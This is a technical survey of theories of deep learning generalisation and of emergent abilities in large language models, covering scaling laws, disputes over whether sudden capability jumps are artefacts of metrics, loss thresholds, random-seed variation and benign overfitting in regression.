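# Theories of deep learning generalisation and the unexpected abilities of large language models

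## What are unexpected abilities, and what must a theory explain?

Deep learning means training neural networks on examples instead of writing rules by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The best-known language models of the early 2020s had tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

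Training starts from random parameters. At each step, an algorithm calculates a penalty from the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average penalty is called the loss. This stage, known as pretraining, trains the network only to predict the next token, and nobody instructs it to add, translate or write programs.

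A theory of deep learning must explain two facts. First, large neural networks generalise, meaning they perform well on data not seen in training, although they could memorise much of their training data. Second, language models gain abilities that nobody trained them for and that often nobody foresaw. Older learning theory, which developed around simple models with few parameters, is of limited help with either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that neural networks generalise better than the older theory can guarantee or explain.

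### The scaling law

One thing about language models is fairly predictable, and that is the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a formula, the best-known scaling law:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

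L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ (Hoffmann and colleagues write E) is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The values of L₀, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to finished training runs.

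The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were somewhat inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. The corrected fit is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, this gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.18 + 0.17, or about 2.17. Increasing both quantities tenfold takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 8.8 for the smaller model and 7.2 for the larger. A perplexity of 8.8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 8.8 equally likely tokens.

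Versions of the formula that fit the data about equally well can give very different predictions beyond it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the constants found by the standard procedure. The resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss at larger scale differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread reflects poor fitting, but on an artificial data set, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

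Even a perfect fit would not predict particular abilities, because its only inputs are N and D and its output is the average loss over all text. Suppose that three-digit sums account for one token in a million, and that learning to add lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 3 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.000003 nats, too little to detect in any fit. Models with the same average loss can also have different abilities.

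Hoffmann and colleagues' results contain a small example. They used the law to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and compared it with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla had the lower loss on all 19 sources of text they tested, including a collection of mathematics problems. It also scored much higher overall on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects. Yet Gopher scored higher in four of those subjects, including college mathematics (37% against 32%) and econometrics (43% against 39%), though gaps of that size may partly be noise.

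The situation in late 2026 is much the same, at far greater scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on its own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These values are not comparable with the 1.97 above, because code is a different kind of text. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

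Loss captures only part of a model's ability. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later stages of training made the models much more capable.

### What counts as emergent

The usual name for these surprises is "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that such an ability therefore cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. On a graph of test score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above chance.

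One example is arithmetic, tested by adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2·10²² arithmetic operations in training. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. The threshold evidently depends on the model family and its training as much as on the task.

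Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with around 5·10²³ operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that their architecture or training objective was the cause and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without such a redesign, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5·10²⁴ training operations.

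The definition doesn't specify how accurate a model must be to count as having an ability. In one set of results on three-digit addition, accuracy rises from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The threshold is 13 billion if any sign of addition counts, but much higher if the model must be accurate enough to be useful. Researchers also dispute whether the jumps come from the models or from how the tests are scored. Wei and colleagues themselves found that, on six tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell while the scores stayed flat.

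Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that this use of the word misses its meaning in the rest of science. There, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter, coarser description predicts its behaviour. Engineers, for example, can calculate the flow of water from pressure and other bulk quantities without following individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues would call a language model's ability emergent only if the model had formed new coarse-grained internal representations that explain its successful performance, so that one can ignore the individual weights.

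They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- adding components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description;
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into an organisation that has a new description;
- the model makes use of compressed internal representations;
- it acquires a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- what it gained on one task serves it on others.

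A jump in score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may fail completely until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) surveys physics, biology and the social sciences and reaches a compatible view. He defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He writes that nobody has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

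The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that language models' abilities already qualify as emergent, because each artificial neuron does a simple sum, the ability belongs to the network as a whole, and in practice nobody can derive the ability from the sums. This requirement is much weaker, and it would cover almost anything a large network does, including what it does badly.

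The choice of definition changes which cases count as emergent. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small network, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found a representation of the board inside it. This is a candidate for emergence in the strict sense, although no one made the model larger. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious about it, because a later analysis described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb. Wei and colleagues classify three-digit addition as emergent from test scores alone, but under the strict definition, no one can tell whether it is emergent without looking inside the network. Most of the literature uses the looser definition, so most theories of emergent abilities mainly explain scores and losses.

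### Three settings

Abilities can appear along different axes, and evidence from one does not automatically carry over to another.

Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so each point on their graphs is a separate network, trained independently of the others. Size can refer to parameters, data or computation. These usually rise together within a model family, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now also train small models on far more text than the scaling law recommends, because small models are cheap to run.

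An ability can also appear during a single training run, while the network's size stays fixed and its weights change step by step. Krakauer and colleagues cite a language model whose loss dropped suddenly as it acquired an internal structure for syntax.

The data mixture is the least familiar axis. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 1.28 million invented biographies, each with five facts such as birth city and employer, into ordinary web text. They trained models with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens in total, varying only the share of biographies. The models recalled almost none of the facts when the share was 30% or less, but about 80% of them when it was 40%. N and D, the scaling law's two inputs, were the same in all the runs, so they cannot explain the difference in recall.

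The same experiments show why the settings need separating. Longer training did not make up for a thin mixture when Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on a 20% mixture. Recall stayed near zero even after they trained it for sixteen times as long, with each biography appearing about 3,000 times. Larger models did learn from mixtures from which smaller ones learned nothing. A theory of what happens during one training run would need a further argument to explain this effect of model size.

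### Three questions for a theory

A theory may try to explain why a network generalises, or why an ability appears at some point instead of improving evenly from the start or never appearing. It may also try to explain which ability appears when. Progress on one of these questions is not necessarily progress on the others, though people often treat it that way.

Hoffmann and colleagues' models show how generalisation differs from having a particular ability. They were trained on each piece of text only once, so their training loss was also a fair estimate of their loss on new text. In that sense both the small and the large models generalised, so this kind of generalisation doesn't explain why one model can add and another cannot. Generalisation in a narrower sense does bear on abilities, since a network that has learned the rule for addition, rather than stored a table of sums, can do sums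 it has never met. But a theory of why training favours the rule over the table may still not explain when a network learns the rule, or whether a given network is large enough to learn it.

Explaining why a threshold exists does not also tell us which abilities will appear beyond it. Gu and colleagues attribute the jumps they found to competition for the model's limited capacity, and they can predict how the critical share of biographies changes with model size. But they knew which knowledge to look for because they had put it in the training data. Doing the same for a commercial model would require a list of its possible abilities and, for each, a measure of how much relevant text the training data contain and how much that text lowers the loss. No such inventory exists. According to Krakauer and colleagues, no theory predicts which tasks larger models will manage through size alone and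 which need a change in internal structure.

Some theorists have a more modest goal. Simon and colleagues hope for a "mechanics" of learning that predicts coarse statistics of training and of the trained network, and they say it should not try to describe everything. Such a theory could achieve its goal without predicting that the next model will be good at breaking into computers.

### Five grades of test

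The evidence for these theories ranges from exact mathematics to experience with commercial models. It falls roughly into five grades.

| Grade of test | What researchers do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved toy model | Derive the course of learning mathematically, for a network simple enough to allow it | Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add |
| Small network trained for the purpose | Train a network on one narrow task and examine it | OthelloGPT |
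| Language model pretrained on controlled data | Train a language model from scratch on text whose relevant part they have designed | The invented biographies of Gu and colleagues |
| Measurement on released language models | Test models that others have built, with little or no control over the training | The comparisons of Wei and colleagues |
| Forecast made in advance | Commit to a prediction before anyone has seen the result | The design of Chinchilla by Hoffmann and colleagues |

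The first four rows are ordered from most controlled to most realistic. In a solved toy model, we know the mechanism but not whether anything similar happens in a language model. In released models, the cause of an ability is uncertain. For example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks on which the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models were close to guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or a different way of encoding digits may explain this, but testing every difference between the models would have cost too much.

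Forecasts also matter because a result is easy to explain once it is known. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times the data with the same computation, would do better. They then trained that model, and it outperformed Gopher. Their forecast concerned loss and overall performance, not any particular ability. Pachocki's expectation of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 was also recorded in advance, but he named none of them, so almost any unexpected ability would confirm it.

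## Are the sudden jumps real, or made by the way abilities are measured?

Wei and colleagues had noticed that loss could fall while test scores stayed flat. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) built a general argument on this kind of mismatch. They argue that many models improve smoothly as they grow, and that the researcher's choice of metric makes the improvement look like a jump.

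### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives a point only if all ten tokens are right, so the model gets the point with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
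| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, a model whose per-token accuracy improves from 0.50 to 0.80 removes more than half its token errors but still fails almost nine answers in ten. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong token per answer on average, yet raises the share of correct answers from 35% to 90%. Someone who saw only the share of correct answers would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

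Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume that the loss per token on the task falls with model size as a power law, (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(c/N)^a), and the exact-match score on an answer of k tokens is roughly exp(−k(c/N)^a). Plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, this score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, with the climb occurring at larger sizes for longer answers. The expected number of wrong tokens, k(1 − exp(−(c/N)^a)), falls gradually over the same range. The researchers acknowledge that real errors are not independent, so the formula for the exact-match score is only approximate.

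The three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% look less dramatic when measured by digit. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the models would get about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. A model earns the point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If a wrong option has a probability of 0.40, the model earns nothing as the right option's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.39, then earns the full point at 0.41. The score on a whole test jumps only if the right option overtakes the wrong ones on many questions at about the same model size.

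Small tests add to the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% scores zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it looks unable to do the task.

### What happened when the metric changed

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. But they tested only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the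 tests could have missed a sharper change between those two sizes.

For other model families, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo mostly had to rely on published results. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and over 92% of the jumps reported in it appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The researchers rescored only a few of the tasks, so we can't conclude that 92% of the jumps would vanish under another metric.

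"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, which were available. It took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's grade jumped and switched to the Brier score. This score is calculated by squaring the difference between the probability a model gives each option and its correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then adding up the squares. Lower scores are better. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

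Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also produced jumps on purpose, in image models that nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their error shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. This proves that a metric can create a jump, though not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say their results don't rule out real emergent abilities.

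A smoother metric is not necessarily a better one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, questions whether token edit distance measures arithmetic at all. If each digit is a token and the correct sum is 5000, this metric ranks 9000, which has one wrong token, above 4999, which has four. People also often need the whole answer to be right, so a jump in exact-match accuracy can matter a great deal in practice even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

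### Cases that resisted

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, using every metric the benchmark provides, including some that give partial credit. Scores on all three tasks still jumped. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in simulations that two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

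The 2025 survey finds that jumps persist on other tasks, including modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation into the phonetic alphabet. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the total gain in score by the typical change between successive models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four successive sizes give a value of 8.5, which is below their cutoff, though most people would call the last increase a jump.

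Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a version of the Brier score that depends only on how much probability the right option gets relative to the other options. The jump became a smooth rise on a set of questions in Persian, but the sharp rise remained on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and on an arithmetic test.

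They then sorted the questions by difficulty and found that the flat stretch before the rise was partly an average of opposite trends. As models grew, they at first got better and then worse on the easy questions, but worse and then better on the hard ones, so the two trends roughly cancelled out. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the size where performance on the easy questions started improving again. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from", and the small models tended to choose an answer that would be right without the negation.

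Smooth metrics also fail to make multiple-choice scores predictable, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up led by the first author of the mirage paper. Schaeffer and colleagues tracked individual questions through the steps that turn a probability into a score. On the ARC Challenge science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. After they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, and using accuracy weakened it further.

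Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01, so the right option has 40% of the total. A larger model might give the right option 0.04, one wrong option 0.06 and the other two 0.01 each. The right option's probability has doubled, but its share has fallen to 33%. A scaling law for the right option's probability alone would not predict this fall.

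Sudden jumps are only one kind of irregular scaling. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and classed 28 of them as scaling irregularly. Some of the 28 show sudden jumps, but on others the scores get worse with scale, rise and fall, or follow no trend.

### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied to the mirage argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. A large model early in training can have the same loss as a small model late in training, so loss puts models of different sizes on one scale. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and ran the copies on 12 tests. On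 each test, the three models followed the same curve, with no visible difference in score between sizes at a given loss.

Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests, which covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

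Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the amount of data is fixed and the loss is L₀ + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant, the loss reaches a threshold η when the model has N₀(η − L₀)^(−1/α) parameters. Below that size, the score stays at chance. The definition also allows for small models that outperform larger ones. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters can score higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion, having been trained on more and better-filtered text.

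To check whether the metric caused the threshold, "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right option and by the Brier score, where lower is better. Neither measure got better than guessing until the loss fell to the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but the paper argues that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option test, a model that ignores the question can lower its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving every option 25% instead of always being certain of option A.

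They suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves have the same flaw. If those Brier scores were averages over the options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks plotted, and the smaller models' smooth improvement only brought them closer to the score that guessing would get. This conclusion depends on a guess about how the benchmark calculated the scores.

The evidence for the threshold is limited, because the rise beyond 2.2 appears in only three training runs. Du and colleagues trained 28 more models, on up to 500 billion tokens each, but all of these stayed near chance on the four tests. They did not try continuous metrics on the word problems, where exact match should produce a jump because a solution takes several steps and only the final answer counts. The value 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their tokeniser, and they propose no mechanism that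 would give four different tests the same threshold.

A much smaller experiment supports the general idea. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models learned a recall task from fewer training examples than smaller ones, but in one test models of every size made the transition at a loss of about 0.065. In another setting, the smallest model made the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

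### The same size, different outcomes

Nearly all the graphs in this debate show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied the effect of repeating the run many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit, because earlier work had found that this lets models generalise to longer sums. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 and, separately, the number of attention heads in each layer. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. For every size, they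 trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed.

At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers while others of the same size mostly could not, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs with an accuracy above 20% rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

This is enough to produce a jump on a graph with one run per size. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success. Another researcher using different seeds may see the switch at a different size. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped with size for one seed and rose in almost a straight line for another.

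One change was abrupt even across the whole set of runs. No runs were highly successful with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer. Above those limits, highly successful runs appeared as a separate cluster, rather than through gradual improvement of the failing models. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which an ability appears in a single run can be much larger than the size it needs.

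They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. For each answer they took the highest loss on any one token, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change, and averaged this over the test. The two clusters were still there.

Repeating the full training of a large model 80 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic case the researchers simulated independent runs. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained all the weights of 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. Hartigan's dip test,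 which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, gave a p-value below 0.001. The version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently at 10%.

The two groups differ mainly in whether a copy had relearned the multiple-choice format. The lower group failed because it did not produce answers in that format, and the upper group began at 25%, which is what guessing gives. The two model sizes are also hard to compare, because the larger model went through its data five times and the smaller one twice. And because all the copies kept most of their original weights, they may have varied less than, or differently from, models trained from scratch. Format alone probably does not explain Du and colleagues' threshold, because their reading-comprehension test used a similar format and its scores rose from the beginning.

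An experiment on grammar did train models from scratch, teaching them to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the sentence's main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can swim will bark", only the main-verb rule gives a correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?" When 90% of the accompanying sentences favoured the correct rule, models with three layers scored around 70% on such cases. Among six-layer models trained with different random seeds, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but some applied the wrong one.

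These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that loss determines ability. The distribution of general training loss across the 80 Qwen copies had a single smooth peak, while their losses on MMLU fell into clusters. Du and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so they could not have seen this kind of variation.

It is less clear whether ordinary pretraining varies as much. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 45 additional pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and finds language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for particular abilities in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, also with ten seeds per size. One prompt contained a string of text followed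 by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten seeds did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The training step at which models learned it varied between seeds and was earlier, on average, in larger models.

Within a training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, but it can make a steady fall in loss look steeper than it is. Baherwani and colleagues found stronger evidence that the jumps are real by taking the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy that had just gained the ability and imposing them on the copy before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rise corresponds to an identifiable change inside the network. However, the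 abilities are simple, and the main tests used one prompt each. When the researchers tried several prompts for the same task, the jumps came at different times.

### What is left to explain

Some reported jumps need no special theory. If the loss on each token of a long answer falls smoothly, exact-match scoring will produce the jump, and a theory only has to explain the smooth fall. Jumps that come from a small test set or a single lucky run need even less explanation. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes, the choice of metric does not explain every case, and it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

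A theory still has to explain why one training run produces a general method for addition while another does not, even when the models are the same size and learn from the same kind of data. It must also explain why a network often acquires such a method within a short stretch of training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that averaging over all the data hides the separate steps, which is why the overall loss can stay smooth.

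A minimum capacity would explain why the smallest networks always fail, but not why the chance of success keeps rising with model size long after a network is big enough to succeed. For MMLU and C-Eval, a theory would also have to derive the loss at which scores rise above random guessing, which so far researchers have only been able to read off a graph.

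## Why does a network that could memorise its data generalise?

The best-known demonstration that networks can memorise their data is an experiment with random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters, correctly classified every training photograph and 86% of new ones. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network with the same settings. It again matched every training label, but it scored 10% on new photographs, the same as guessing.

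Random labels follow no pattern, so the network must have memorised them. Doing so lengthened training by only a small factor. A larger network memorised 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

Engineers discourage memorising with techniques known as regularisation, such as penalising large weights and cropping the training photographs at random. The CIFAR-10 network scored 89% on new photographs with both of these techniques and 86% with neither, so regularisation helped a little, but most of the generalisation came from something else.

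Older theory bounds the gap between training and test error by measuring the hypothesis space, the set of all functions a network could compute with some setting of its parameters. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well, on average, the best-fitting function in the set matches random labels of +1 and −1. It is near 0 for a set that can't fit random labels and 1 for a set that can fit any labels. At 1, the bound guarantees only that the test error is no more than 100%. The VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way, also gives no useful bound for a set that can fit any labels.

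These measures don't depend on the true labels, so they give the same bound whether the labels are real or random. On random labels, the gap between training and test error was 90 percentage points. The bound must therefore be at least 90 points even for the real labels, where the gap was only 14.

Noisy data cause a further problem. Suppose 10% of labels are unpredictable mistakes, so even the best classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that a network that fits such training data perfectly has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training and test error, however much data it learns from. Yet it may still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks still fitted every label, and test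 error rose gradually with the share of random labels.

### A linear example

Benign overfitting can also occur in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. If there are more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the examples exactly. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks, finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights if it starts from zero.

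Take 100 examples in which y = 2x plus random noise, with x and the noise both about 1 in size. Add 10,000 weak features, which are random numbers of about 0.01 that have nothing to do with y. If the model gives x the weight a, the weak features must make up the remainder, y − ax, on every example. The smallest weights that can do this have a sum of squares of about Σ(y − ax)² / (10,000 × 0.01²), which is simply Σ(y − ax)². Gradient descent therefore finds approximately the a that minimises

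a² + Σ(y − ax)²

This is ridge regression, a standard method that adds a penalty on squared weights (the ridge) to the squared error. Here the penalty comes from the weak features, although nobody put one into the model. It shrinks *a* only from 2 to about 1.98. The estimate also has an ordinary sampling error of about 0.1.

On a new example, the weak features take new random values and their contributions mostly cancel. Memorising the noise in all 100 examples therefore typically shifts the prediction by only about 0.1, a tenth of the size of the noise.

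With fewer features, memorising the noise does much more harm. The table shows the average squared error that fitting the noise in 100 examples adds on new data, when the noise has variance 1 and the features are independent, normally distributed and equally strong.

| Number of features | Extra squared error from fitting noise |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
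| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With close to 100 features, the model has little or no choice of weights and needs very large ones to fit the noise, which makes its predictions on new data erratic. With many more features, the solution with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across them. On a graph of test error against model size, the error often falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the data, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, also appears in some neural networks as engineers widen their layers.

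Extra features can be harmful. If 1,000 equally strong features share the true pattern, a learner can recover only about a tenth of it from 100 examples. Overfitting was benign in the earlier example because one strong feature carried the pattern and many weak ones absorbed the noise. So even in this simple case, generalisation depends on the structure of the data as well as on the learner.

In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) calculate the average training and test error of ridge regression when the numbers of features and examples are both very large. A finite sample distorts the estimate of how the features vary together. They show that, on average, these distortions have the same effect as a larger ridge penalty would have if the true relationships were known. Physicists call this renormalisation, because the effect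 of many small random details amounts to a change in one parameter.

This account implies double descent. It also implies that test error follows a power law when the strengths of the features do, so a smooth scaling law doesn't require a neural network.

In Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better*, Pehlevan suggests the same mechanism may explain why large networks avoid overfitting. The mathematics applies to models whose features stay fixed during training, so it doesn't establish this. Neural networks behave approximately like such models in the lazy regime, but not when they learn their own features.

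### A soft preference for simple solutions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. The traditional way to prevent overfitting was to restrict what a model could represent. Wilson instead recommends a model that can represent almost anything, combined with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for simpler solutions among those that fit the data.

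Wilson's main example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … up to a high power, with a penalty γ^j·w_j² on each coefficient, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on the tenth power is 512 times that on the first. When the data lie on a straight line, the model stays close to a line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. When the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers to fit the noise. Wilson shows a polynomial of order 150 that does both. In another test, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15, on three problems and at every data set size.

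Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method. The Gaussian process fits all the labels, and its accuracy on new photographs declines gradually as more labels become random.

To make the argument precise, he uses a result known as the countable hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n)

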